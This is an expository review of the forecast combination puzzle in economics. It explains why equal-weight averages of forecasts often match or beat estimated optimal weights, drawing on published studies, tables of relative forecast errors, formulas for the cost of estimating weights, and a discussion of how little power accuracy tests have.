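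Clemen and Winkler calculated the weights for each forecast from a rolling window of the previous 20 sets of errors, which left about 25 forecasts to evaluate at each horizon. They scored every method on the same dates. The table gives the MSFE of three kinds of estimated weights relative to that of equal weights, so a value above 1 means the plain average was more accurate.

| Series and horizon | Estimated optimal weights | Inverse-MSFE weights | Regression with a constant |
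|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 1 quarter | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.69 |
| Nominal, 2 quarters | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Nominal, 3 quarters | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nominal, 4 quarters | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Real, 1 quarter | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| Real, 2 quarters | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Real, 3 quarters | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Real, 4 quarters | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.28 |

The estimated optimal weights, which use the full covariance matrix, did worse than the plain average in seven of the eight rows. Averaged over the rows, the MSFE was 17.6% lower with equal weights. The correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, high enough to make the weights very unstable. In an extreme case, the weights were estimated from only five past errors and ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was a fall of 9.0%. Actual growth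 was 6.8%.

Forcing the combined forecast to lie between the lowest and highest individual forecasts prevents such failures, but it lowered the MSFE of the estimated optimal weights by only 6.9% on average. Ignoring the correlations worked much better, and the inverse-MSFE weights stayed within about 6% of the plain average in every row. This is weak evidence that past accuracy is useful, because the four models were about equally accurate, which kept weights based on accuracy alone close to a quarter each.

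Granger and Ramanathan had recommended the regression with a constant two years earlier, based on their hog price forecasts. For real GNP it did worse than the plain average at every horizon, by 20% to 66%. For nominal GNP it did better at three and four quarters, so the two papers conflict less than Clemen and Winkler suggested, but a forecaster could not have known from the earlier errors to use it only in those two cases.

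Clemen and Winkler also tried putting all the weight on one model. Always using the model with the smallest error on the previous forecast gave an MSFE 12.2% below that of the estimated optimal weights, but using the one with the largest error also gave an MSFE 10.6% below. The latest error evidently carried very little information about which model would do well next. Giving recent errors slightly more weight in the covariance matrix improved the forecasts a little, but heavy discounting of older errors increased the average absolute error by as much as 23.4%. Shorter windows of 5, 10 or 15 errors brought no worthwhile gain.

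Twenty-five forecasts per horizon is a small sample, and all of them come from one country in the turbulent years around 1980. Clemen and Winkler say they used the 20 preceding observations, but at four quarters ahead, the outcomes of the latest of those forecasts would not yet have been known when the next forecast was due. If they did include those observations, the estimated weights had an unfair advantage, which makes their losses to the plain average more striking. The similarity of the four models matters more, because it favours equal weights. Clemen and Winkler expected estimated weights to do better when the models differed more, and more consistently, in accuracy.

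Other early evidence was more favorable to estimated weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights. Two were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the plain average. Clemen interpreted the results as further support for ignoring correlations between forecast errors.

### Output growth in seven countries

Stock and Watson, whose study gave the puzzle its name, forecast output growth in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with quarterly data for 1959 to 1999. Each model predicted growth from growth's own recent values and one other variable, such as a share price index, an interest rate or the money supply. With up to 73 such predictors per country, the pools of models were much larger and more uneven than Clemen and Winkler's, and many of the models were poor. A predictor that worked in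 one country or decade often failed in another.

Stock and Watson forecast growth in real GDP and in industrial production over the next two, four and eight quarters. The French GDP series was too short to use, which leaves 39 combinations of country, series and horizon. Their design has the three consecutive periods that a fair test needs. They first estimated the models' coefficients on data from before 1973. The errors of the models' forecasts from 1973 onward could then be used to set the weights, and the evaluation of the combined forecasts began in the second half of 1981 for the shortest horizon.

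Stock and Watson compared combination methods that differ in how strongly the weights depend on each model's recent record. The plain average does not depend on it at all, and weights inversely proportional to discounted squared errors depend on it a little. Other methods estimate the weights by regression and then shrink them towards equal weights, or let the regression weights change from quarter to quarter. Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, including the plain average, were those least sensitive to recent performance.

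*An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling* (Weigt and Wilfling, 2018) reprints the detailed results for the plain average and for three versions of the drifting weights, which differ in the setting (0.1, 0.2 or 0.4) that controls how fast the weights may change. The table averages these results over the thirteen country and series pairs at each horizon. All values are MSFEs relative to an autoregression.

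| Horizon | Plain average | Slow weights (0.1) | Medium weights (0.2) | Fast weights (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Four quarters | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Eight quarters | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Lowest and highest of all 39 | 0.86 to 1.16 | 0.32 to 1.53 | 0.37 to 1.94 | 0.45 to 2.31 |

On these figures, estimated weights beat the plain average if they move slowly. The order is the same in a ranking that gives less influence to the more volatile of the two output series. The average loss is 8.4% below the plain average's with slow weights, 1.0% below it with medium weights and 9.2% above it with fast weights. Slower weights were also better in the last decade of forecasts, from mid-1990 to the end of 1999, when the average relative MSFEs were 0.91 for slow weights, 0.99 for medium and 1.08 for fast.

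But the advantage of the slow weights varies a lot between countries. They beat the plain average in 27 of the 39 cases, tied in three and lost in nine, and all nine losses were in Britain or the United States. They never beat it in the United States. Most of the average gain comes from Italy and Japan. For Italian GDP over eight quarters, the slow weights had a relative MSFE of 0.32, against 0.96 for the plain average. For British GDP at the same horizon, they had 1.53, against 1.06. Without Italy and Japan, the two methods perform nearly the same over the remaining 27 cases, averaging 0.96 for the slow weights and 0.97 for the plain average.

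The 39 cases are also not independent, because each country's results come from the same years and from overlapping pools of predictors. At the eight-quarter horizon, the evaluation runs from 1983 to 1997, which allows only seven separate two-year periods. The evidence is closer to seven observations, one for each country, and estimated weights did much better than a plain average in two of them.

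In the table, the plain average was only 4% better than an autoregression at two quarters and no better at eight. But its worst MSFE was only 16% above the autoregression's, while the worst MSFE for the fast weights was more than twice the autoregression's. A forecaster who wants to avoid large failures could reasonably prefer the plain average to the slow weights, even though the slow weights did better on average.

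The forecast combination puzzle, as Stock and Watson named it, conflicts with two natural expectations. One is that weights calculated from a long record should beat weights that ignore it if the variances and covariances of the errors stay constant. The other is that weights that follow recent performance should beat fixed weights if the models' relative accuracy keeps changing. Relative accuracy did keep changing in the seven countries, yet the schemes that followed recent performance most closely did worst. Stock and Watson concluded that this is hard to explain with the standard theory, which assumes a stable environment. Most explanations offered since then start from the error in estimating the weights.

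Stock and Watson's earlier study, *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, used 49 methods and 215 monthly US series to examine how heavily a combination should favour the methods that are currently doing best. In Elliott's summary, plain averages did as well as more complicated combinations, but Stock and Watson tested only one of the simpler schemes from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, not its optimal weights. That limits what the comparison can add to the puzzle, because the simpler schemes seldom differ enough from equal weights to do much better or worse than a plain average.

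### Panels of economists

A survey panel differs from a pool of models in ways that affect the weights. Panel members read the same news and can see one another's published forecasts, so their forecasts rarely differ much. Members also change jobs, alter their methods and skip surveys. A model applies the same rule throughout, and a researcher can compute what it would have forecast in any past quarter, so its record is complete.

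Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested estimated weights on such a panel, the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They combined its forecasts of euro area GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, one and two years ahead. The competitors of the plain average came from five families:

- trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest
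- common factors extracted from the panel's forecasts
- weights based on each forecaster's past performance
- least squares estimates of the optimal weights
- Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights towards a simple target

The working-paper version calls the test "pseudo real-time", meaning the researchers ran it afterwards but tried to reproduce what someone combining the forecasts at each date could have done.

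For growth and unemployment, few of the schemes were more accurate than the plain average, but for inflation there was stronger evidence that estimated weights improved accuracy. These results are the most direct evidence on long horizons among the studies here. Genre and colleagues were nonetheless reluctant to recommend replacing the plain average, because they had tried many schemes and some were bound to look good by luck. If twenty schemes were no better than the plain average, and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing significantly better, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Schemes built from the same forecasts are not independent, which lowers the figure but does not remove the problem.

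To allow for this, they used White's reality check, named after the econometrician Halbert White. It resamples the record many times to estimate how far the best of all the schemes would beat the plain average if none were truly better. The actual winning margin is then compared with those simulated ones, instead of being judged as if the winner had been the only candidate. After applying this correction, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the gains they had found would persist.

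Choosing settings with hindsight increased the measured gain in Weigt and Wilfling's own experiment. They predicted each model's next error from the models' past errors, used these predictions to correct the forecasts, and took a plain average of the corrected forecasts. With the main settings fixed beforehand, one version of the correction reduced the average loss by 5.1% relative to the uncorrected average, and another increased it by 3.9%. When they chose the best settings afterwards for each of the 39 cases, the reduction was 17.9%. They treat the 17.9% as an upper bound, since no forecaster could have known which settings to use.

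The ECB survey also had a short history, and its first two-year forecasts could not be compared with outcomes until 2001. Ten years of quarterly surveys provide 40 rounds, but only about 32 would have yielded a two-year error by the end of that period. Many respondents miss some rounds, so two forecasters who each answered most of them may have considerably fewer rounds in common. Estimating a covariance for every pair in a panel of several dozen people from so few errors is close to hopeless. If estimated optimal weights fail under these conditions, that is weak evidence of how they would perform with a long record of a few very different models.

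Some researchers have still found gains over a plain average on panels of forecasters. Carson Agnew, in a 1985 study listed in Clemen's bibliography, found that Bayesian weights that changed as results came in beat both the mean and the median forecast in the Blue Chip survey of US economic forecasters. More recently, Diebold and Shin reported that averages over selected subsets of the ECB panel beat the plain average of the full panel.

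Equal weights probably suit a panel of professional economists better than a pool of models. Panel members tend to be about equally accurate, as Elliott and Liao found in the American survey, so there is little to gain from weighting them unequally. Models in a pool may differ more, since a researcher can add one built on a worthless predictor, and the plain average will give it the same weight as the best model. The good performance of equal weights is therefore more surprising in Stock and Watson's pools than in a panel of economists.

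Clemen and Winkler's four forecasters fall somewhere between survey forecasters and models that use deliberately different predictors. Clemen and Winkler called them econometric models, but the forecasting firms of that period routinely adjusted their models' output by judgement, and all of them wanted to avoid being badly wrong in front of clients. The high correlations and similar accuracy of the four are closer to what surveys show than to what one would expect from such models.

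### Does the same hold outside macroeconomics?

Simple methods also do well in reviews of forecasting in general, though these reviews cover more than weights. Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and in the 25 that gave numbers, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average.

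They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand the method, the relationships in its models, and how the models relate to one another and to the decision. Comparisons between short and long equations therefore count alongside comparisons between equal and estimated weights, so the 27% does not measure how much estimating weights increases forecast error. Their verdict is also more one-sided than Armstrong's earlier count. According to Clemen's bibliography, Armstrong's 1984 review of extrapolation methods found that sophisticated methods were no better than simple ones in 28 of 39 studies.

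The results of a later competition, M4 in 2018, favored estimated weights more clearly. Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos compared 61 methods on 100,000 series from economics, finance, industry and other fields. One of their benchmarks was a plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. Only 17 of the submitted methods did at least as well as this average. A median of four standard models, which also requires no estimated weights, finished sixth.

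More complex methods took the top two places. Slawek Smyl's winning method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and its average percentage error was more than 9% below that of the plain average. The runner-up, a weighted average of nine standard forecasting methods, had an error about 7% below that of the plain average. A machine-learning model set its weights for each series from features such as the strength of the trend and seasonal pattern.

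Part of the runner-up's lead may come from having nine methods in its pool instead of three, so the 7% does not measure the value of the weights alone. The runner-up used 100,000 series to learn which methods suit which kind of data, so it did not need to infer the weights for a series from that series' own few errors. A central bank forecasting its own country's unemployment has one series and perhaps 60 quarterly errors. To use the same approach, it would have to assume that thousands of unrelated series are a good guide to that one.

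### Hard to beat is not the same as optimal

All of these studies compare equal weights with estimated weights, not with the optimal ones. When equal weights win, some other set of weights may still have been far more accurate, but the forecaster had too little data to find it. In the Italian results, weights cut the MSFE by two thirds over fifteen years, which suggests that equal weights were not close to the best available there.

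No estimation method does well in enough cases to be a safe choice. The regression with a constant was more accurate than the other methods for hog prices and for nominal GNP a year ahead, but much less accurate than a plain average for real GNP. Slowly drifting weights were excellent for Italy and poor for Britain, over the same years and with the same procedure. A forecaster could not have told from past errors which method would do well. Many of the smaller differences may also be luck, since tests of forecast accuracy often cannot distinguish between two sets of weights on samples of this size.

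Inverse-MSFE weights come closest to an exception. They did about as well as the plain average for US output and avoided the very poor forecasts produced by weights from the full covariance matrix. When the models are similar in accuracy, inverse-MSFE weights are nearly equal, which limits both the risk of using them and the potential gain. Equal weights are a sensible default for a forecaster with a short record and no strong reason to trust one model over another. The studies give much less reason to rule out estimated weights when the record is long or some models are clearly worse than the others.

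## How much accuracy does estimating the weights cost?

A forecaster who estimates the optimal weights for *m* models from *T* past outcomes should expect an MSFE above the optimum by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*, and sometimes by much more. Equal weights avoid this loss of accuracy but give up any improvement the optimal weights would have brought. The usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle is that this improvement is smaller than the loss from estimating the weights. For example, if equal weights have an MSFE 5% above the optimum and estimated weights have one 10% above it, equal weights are more accurate.

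### Two models of similar accuracy

The U-shaped MSFE curve for two models has a simple form in terms of the optimal weight *w*₀ and *D*, the average squared gap between the forecasts:

MSFE(*w*) = MSFE(*w*₀) + *D*(*w* − *w*₀)².

The loss from a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from *w*₀. Equal weights are always off by ½ − *w*₀. An estimated weight is off by a different amount in each sample, and if it is correct on average, its average squared distance from *w*₀ is its variance. Equal weights are therefore more accurate on average when (½ − *w*₀)² is smaller than that variance.

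Smith and Wallis (2009) proposed this explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They concluded that if the optimal weights are equal or nearly so, a plain average should be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights. They supported the argument with simulations and an approximate formula for the variance of the estimated weight. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, adds that competing forecasts often have similar error variances in practice, which brings the optimal weights close to a half.

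In the earlier example, the errors of models A and B have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, and the optimal weight on A is 0.68. If the errors are independent over time, the variance of the estimated weight is roughly MSFE(*w*₀)/(*TD*). With 20 past outcomes, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.19, slightly more than the distance of 0.18 between equal weights and the optimum, so equal weights are slightly more accurate. With 60 outcomes, the standard deviation falls to 0.11 and the estimated weights are more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate at about 22 outcomes.

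Suppose B's standard deviation is 1.05 instead of 1.2. The optimal weight on A is then 0.55, and equal weights have an MSFE only 0.3% above the optimum. Estimated weights need about 315 outcomes, or almost eighty years of quarterly data, to match the accuracy of equal weights.

Multiplying the variance of the weight by *D* cancels *D* and gives the loss of accuracy from estimating the weight, MSFE(*w*₀)/*T*. When two forecasts are very similar, the estimated weight is erratic, but a wrong weight does little harm because it barely changes the combined forecast. High correlations therefore don't by themselves increase the average loss of accuracy. They become dangerous when forecasts that were close together in the sample used to estimate the weights later move apart, as in Clemen and Winkler's forecast of a 9% fall in output.

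Smith and Wallis also supported the older advice that a forecaster who estimates weights should ignore the covariances, because inverse-MSFE weights, which leave them out, vary much less from sample to sample. When they re-examined an application by Stock and Watson that combined many forecasts, they found that the plain average's advantage had "no practical significance". Estimating weights brought no benefit there, but a forecaster would have lost little accuracy by doing it.

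### Weights that depend on chance

The usual formula for the MSFE of a combination treats the weights as fixed. Claeskens and colleagues recalculated the MSFE with random weights, since a different sample would have given different ones. This randomness adds variance to the combined forecast. If the weight is independent of the new forecasts, the extra variance for two models is the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, which is the loss of accuracy derived above.

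Random weights can also bias the combination even when every model in it is unbiased. With two models, A and B, the bias equals the covariance between A's weight and the difference between the forecasts (A minus B). Suppose growth is 2%. Half the time A forecasts 3% and B forecasts 1%, and half the time the reverse, so both models are right on average. If A's weight is 0.6 when its forecast is the higher one and 0.4 when it is the lower one, the combined forecast is always 2.2%. The weights can be correlated with the forecasts in this way because forecasters often estimate the weights and the models from the same data. This bias matters less than the added variance. Adding a constant to the combination removes the bias, and it was negligible in the simulations that Claeskens and colleagues ran.

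The proof that the optimal combination cannot do worse than its best member does not apply to estimated weights, because they are random. For example, when the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the optimal combination's MSFE is only 0.3% below A's. A forecaster would then need more than 324 past outcomes to expect a combination with estimated weights to beat A alone.

Claeskens and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by estimating the weights, using a simulation based on one by Smith and Wallis. Each value in the series depends on the previous two values plus a random shock. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before it. Both forecasts use the correct coefficients, so the weights are the only source of estimation error. Claeskens and colleagues estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times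 for each pair of coefficients. The table gives the resulting error variances, which are practically equal to the MSFEs because the bias is small.

| Coefficients on the last two values | Average estimated optimal weight on the first forecast | Equal weights | Inverse-MSFE weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
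| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the two coefficients are equal, both forecasts are equally accurate and equal weights are optimal. In that case, estimating the optimal weights raised the error variance by 3% to 4%, close to the 1/30 given by the formula, while inverse-MSFE weights barely raised it. In the last row, where one forecast is far more accurate than the other, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance about 16% lower than equal weights did.

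Claeskens and colleagues say that estimated weights generally did better when the coefficients differed. Their figures support this for inverse-MSFE weights, which beat equal weights in 10 of the 13 settings, but the estimated optimal weights were clearly better in only five settings and worse in seven. Thirty observations were enough to benefit from a large difference in accuracy but not from a moderate one.

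### The cost for a larger pool

For a pool of *m* models, Elliott and Liao use the standard result that a regression with *m* − 1 free weights raises the expected MSFE by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)/*T*. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights on average only if

(MSFE with equal weights − optimal MSFE) / optimal MSFE > (*m* − 1)/*T*.

The left side is the relative gain from the optimal weights and depends on the models, while the right side depends only on the number of models and the length of the record.

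The formula is an approximation for long records. If the errors are normally distributed, regression theory gives an exact proportional increase in MSFE of (*m* − 1)/(*T* − *m*), which is noticeably higher than the approximation when *m* is large relative to *T*. Elliott and Liao's simulations match the exact formula. With eight forecasts, 100 observations and an optimal MSFE of 1.375, the simulated MSFE was 1.480, as the exact formula predicts, while the approximation gives 1.471.

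| Pool and record | Approximate cost | Exact cost with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 40 quarters | 10% | 11% |
| 4 models, 20 quarters | 15% | 19% |
| 20 models, 80 quarters | 24% | 32% |
| 5 models, 480 months | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The second row matches Clemen and Winkler's test, where the estimated optimal weights had an MSFE about 21% above that of equal weights. The four models were similar in accuracy and there was probably little to gain from unequal weights, so estimation error can account for nearly all of the difference.

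For the largest pools in Stock and Watson's seven-country study, estimating the weights would lose too much accuracy. With 73 models, it would take 720 quarters (180 years) of data to reduce the loss to about 10%.

Elliott and Liao chose their assumptions to favour estimation. They assume that every forecast is unbiased, that the variances and covariances of the errors never change, and that each forecaster has a complete record of *T* forecasts one period ahead. Real records usually violate at least one of these conditions. The optimal weights may change over time, survey respondents skip rounds, and forecasts several quarters ahead have overlapping errors, so each new outcome adds less information than it would if the errors didn't overlap. All of these problems make the loss of accuracy larger than the table shows.

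### How much is there to gain?

To compare gains and losses in accuracy in real forecasts, Elliott and Liao used predictions of real GDP from the American SPF. They formed every group of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. For each triplet, they calculated the MSFE of the plain average and of the combination with estimated optimal weights, both on the data used to estimate the weights and on other data.

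On the estimation data, the optimal weights were always more accurate than equal weights, as they must be. Out of sample, equal weights were more accurate in about half of the triplets, which suggests that the gain from optimal weighting and the accuracy lost by estimating the weights were usually of similar size. For three forecasters and 40 quarters, the loss is about 5%, and it would be larger if some of those quarters were used only for evaluation.

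Thirty-six forecasters are enough to form 7,140 triplets, so the same people and recessions recur across them, and the evidence is weaker than the number of triplets suggests. Equal weights also won only half the time, which is less often than the puzzle might lead one to expect. That result fits a pool of three forecasters, where estimating the weights loses little accuracy. With ten forecasters, the loss from estimating them on 40 quarters would be at least 22%.

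Elliott and Liao then asked how large the gain could be in pools that resemble the survey. They split each forecast error into a shock nobody could have predicted and the forecaster's own noise, which is the difference between the forecast and the best possible prediction. Based on the survey data, they assumed that the noise is equally variable for all forecasters and that no two forecasters' noise is negatively correlated. They also assumed that no optimal weight is negative.

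They drew correlations at random within these limits, giving the shock and the noise the same variance. In the vast majority of draws, the MSFE with equal weights was less than 5% above the optimum. With seven forecasts, the gain from using optimal instead of equal weights was nearly always smaller than the 6% that estimating the weights from 100 observations adds to the MSFE. With 200 observations, or fifty years of quarterly data, estimation adds 3%, which was still more than the gain in about 90% of draws.

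If the forecasters' noise is mostly independent, a simple average of fifty forecasts already removes most of it, so even the optimal weights can add little accuracy. Elliott and Liao prove that the two methods become equally accurate as the pool grows, provided that no single pattern of shared noise becomes ever more important. Meanwhile, the accuracy lost by estimating the weights keeps increasing as the pool grows.

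### Drop some forecasts and average the rest

Elliott and Liao's random draws show the typical gain. They also worked out which correlations produce the largest gain under the same assumptions. With those correlations, the optimal weights are zero for some forecasts and equal for all the others.

A pool of three forecasters shows why. In this example, the shock and each forecaster's noise have a variance of 1. Forecasters A and B have uncorrelated noise, and C's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The average of A and B has a noise variance of 0.5, and its covariance with C's noise is also 0.5. Moving weight from that average to C raises the variance, though only slightly at first, because C's noise is more variable than the average's, so the best weight on C is zero.

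Dropping C gives an MSFE of 1.50, against 1.56 for the average of all three. The relative gain is 3.7%, so a regression with two free weights needs about 54 observations to do as well as that average. The shock adds 1.0 to the MSFE whatever the weights are, but it also makes the weights harder to estimate. Without it, the gain would be 11% and 18 observations would be enough. Equal weights are therefore harder to beat when the outcome is hard to predict.

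In larger pools, dropping forecasts brings the greatest gain when the dropped forecasts are nearly identical. If six of eight forecasters make nearly the same prediction, a plain average gives that prediction three quarters of the weight. Elliott and Liao think this is unlikely in practice, since a forecaster would notice six copies of one forecast. In a very large pool, the gain can reach only about 4% if the best rule keeps four fifths of the forecasts, but it can approach 60% if the rule keeps one fifth.

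These results led Elliott and Liao to a new method. The forecaster calculates the plain average of every subset of the pool and uses the subset whose average had the lowest MSFE in the weight-estimation sample. Eight forecasts give 247 subsets of two or more, which a computer can check almost instantly. The search can still pick a subset that did well by luck, but it cannot produce the extreme weights that a regression sometimes does.

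The next table compares the methods in Elliott and Liao's simulations for the case of seven forecasts and 100 observations, where the shock and the noise each have a variance of 1. The column of optimal weights gives the MSFE a forecaster could achieve only by knowing the true covariances.

| Correlations between the forecasters' noise | Optimal weights | Estimated optimal weights | Equal weights | Drop and average |
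|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, best rule keeps 2 of 7 | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |
| Largest gain, best rule keeps 6 of 7 | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Random, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| Random, negative weights possible | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

Dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest worked very well when most of the pool was redundant. When only one forecast was worth dropping, searching for it added more error than dropping it removed, and the plain average of all seven was better. In the random draws without negative weights, the method did better than regression but worse than the plain average. Elliott and Liao tested it only in simulations, not on real forecasts.

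The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that estimation error explains the puzzle. Once Elliott and Liao allowed negative optimal weights, the estimated weights beat the plain average in all sixteen settings they simulated, usually by a few percent. Whether estimated weights win therefore depends on the assumption that optimal weights can't be negative, which has the least support of the assumptions. The survey data show similar variances and positive correlations, but neither implies that the optimal weights are positive. In the pool of three, raising C's correlation with A and B from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the best weight on C to −1/3 and increases the gain from 3.7% to 9.1%. A regression then needs only about 22 observations to break even.

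Equal weights still won about half the time on the real triplets, where negative weights were allowed. Either large gains from negative weights are rare among actual forecasters, or the records were too short or too unstable for a regression to detect them. We can't tell which from the proportion of wins alone.

### Matching the best model or improving on it

All of these comparisons assume that the forecaster is trying to find the best combination. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that this is often the wrong goal. Sometimes one model in the pool is about as good as any combination, and the forecaster only needs to identify it. They call this "combining for adaptation". In other pools, each model has information that the others lack, so a combination can beat them all. They call trying to find that combination "combining for improvement".

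Matching the best single model requires less data than matching the best combination. With *K* models and *T* observations, the unavoidable loss of accuracy in matching the best model is proportional to log(*K*)/*T*. For matching the best combination with non-negative weights, it is proportional to *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* when *T* exceeds *K*². With five models and 40 observations, the second expression is about seven times the first. Both leave out unknown constants, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Unlike the earlier formula, these expressions don't require unbiased forecasts or stable variances.

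Qian and colleagues illustrated the distinction with two simulations. In one, a model uses the variable that drives the outcome, while its competitor always predicts the historical average, so combining them gains nothing. The best method was AFTER, a procedure by co-author Yuhong Yang that reduces a model's weight exponentially as its squared errors accumulate, so nearly all the weight soon goes to the most accurate model. A regression on the two forecasts did worse than AFTER throughout, and worse than even equal weights when the driving variable had little influence.

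In the other simulation, the outcome depends on two independent variables, and each model uses one of them. This time AFTER was less accurate than the plain average, because it searched for a single best model when both were needed. The regression did best when the variables had a strong influence on the outcome and worst when they had a weak one.

The second simulation also shows that equal weights can be the best weights that sum to one and still do worse than weights that don't. If both variables and the random shock have a variance of 1, either model alone has an MSFE of 2.0 and their average has one of 1.5, the lowest possible with weights that sum to one. But each model predicts only its own variable's contribution, so adding the forecasts instead of averaging them, which gives each a weight of one, lowers the MSFE to 1.0. An unrestricted regression can estimate these weights if it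 has enough data. Granger's example of two forecasters with private news works in the same way, with a public forecast of zero.

The accuracy of equal weights also depends on which forecasts are in the pool. When Qian and colleagues added a worthless forecast or an exact copy of an existing one, the plain average became less accurate, while AFTER hardly changed. They suspect that published studies seldom show this sensitivity because researchers usually discard poor models before combining. In a simulation with twenty candidate models, AFTER's MSFE was about 5% below the plain average's when the pool kept the best 80%. When it kept only the best 10%, their MSFEs were practically equal. Published results may also be selective, since a paper is more surprising when a sophisticated method loses to a plain average than when it wins.

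Qian and colleagues' remedy is to treat the plain average as one more forecast. The forecaster calculates a plain average, an AFTER combination and a regression combination, then uses AFTER again to choose among the three. They tested this on American SPF forecasts of inflation, real GDP growth and unemployment from 1968 to 1990, averaging the results over horizons of one to four quarters. Depending on the series, the MSFE of AFTER alone ranged from 10% below that of equal weights to 13% above it. The two-stage version ranged from 10% below to 3% above. This is a good result for a method that needs no prior judgement about the pool, although three series from one survey are a limited test.

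### Is estimation error enough?

The regression weights in the same test did far worse, with an MSFE 64% to 117% above that of equal weights. The pools had 13 or 14 forecasters, and the first weights were estimated from only about 22 quarters of data. Even so, estimation error under ideal conditions does not seem to explain the whole loss. If the record grew from 22 to 88 quarters, estimating 14 coefficients with normal errors would have raised the MSFE by roughly 50% on average, and any gain from better weights should have offset part of that increase.

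Several things could explain the remainder. Large errors in the 1970s may have distorted the coefficients more than normally distributed errors would have, and the best weights may have changed over the period. Qian and colleagues also used data in which other researchers had filled in forecasts for people who skipped a survey, so part of each forecaster's record was artificial.

Estimated weights may also do poorly because forecast errors persist from one quarter to the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* splits each error into a part that was predictable when the forecast was made and a part that was not, and estimates the weights with a method that allows for this persistence. On American SPF data, optimal weights had done poorly out of sample, and the correction made them competitive. The forecasters and the number of weights stayed the same, so a shortage of data cannot have been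 the only problem with the original estimates.

Estimation error is an even weaker explanation for the success of equal weights when the record is long and the pool small. With five models and 480 months, estimating the weights reduces accuracy by less than 1%, and in many of Elliott and Liao's simulated pools the gain from optimal weights would be larger than that. If equal weights still won by several percent on such a record, the cause would have to be something other than the number of observations, most likely a change in the optimal weights. But a longer record doesn't help if the forecaster keeps adding models, which is why Claeskens and colleagues object to the idea that estimation error simply vanishes in large samples.

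Large differences in accuracy also weaken the case for equal weights. If A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, B's have one of 2.0 and the two are uncorrelated, equal weights have an MSFE 56% above the optimum. Even a handful of past outcomes should then be enough to estimate better weights. These don't need to be precise, because inverse-MSFE weights, or dropping B, would capture most of the gain.

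## Can accuracy tests tell two sets of weights apart?

Macroeconomic forecasters usually have too little data for accuracy tests to tell two sets of weights apart. When a study finds no statistically significant difference between estimated and equal weights, the two may be equally accurate, or the evaluation sample may be too short to reveal a difference. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual test is unsuited to comparing combinations of the same models, and that this produces the puzzle.

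### The Diebold-Mariano test

The econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. For each date in the evaluation sample, the researcher subtracts one method's squared error from the other's. If the methods are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is

DM = √*P* × *d̄* / *σ̂*,

where *d̄* is the average difference over *P* forecasts and *σ̂* is an estimate of how much the differences vary, adjusted for any correlation between one date and the next. The researcher rejects equal accuracy if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Those thresholds come from the normal distribution, which the statistic approaches as the sample grows.

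A test's size is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy when the methods are equally accurate. With thresholds of ±1.96, the size should be 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects that hypothesis when one method is more accurate. A test with 20% power misses a real difference four times out of five.

The test can have little power, as models A and B from the earlier example show. At a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weights have an MSFE of 0.87, against 0.91 for equal weights. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the difference in squared errors has a mean of 0.039 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Over 60 quarters, the test statistic would average about 0.8, and the test would have a power of about 13%. Even a forecaster who knew the optimal weights exactly would need about 350 quarters of evaluation data, or nearly ninety years, for an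 even chance of rejecting equal weights. Yet estimated weights are already the better choice for these two models after about 22 past outcomes, so a forecaster could benefit from using them for decades before a test confirmed the improvement.

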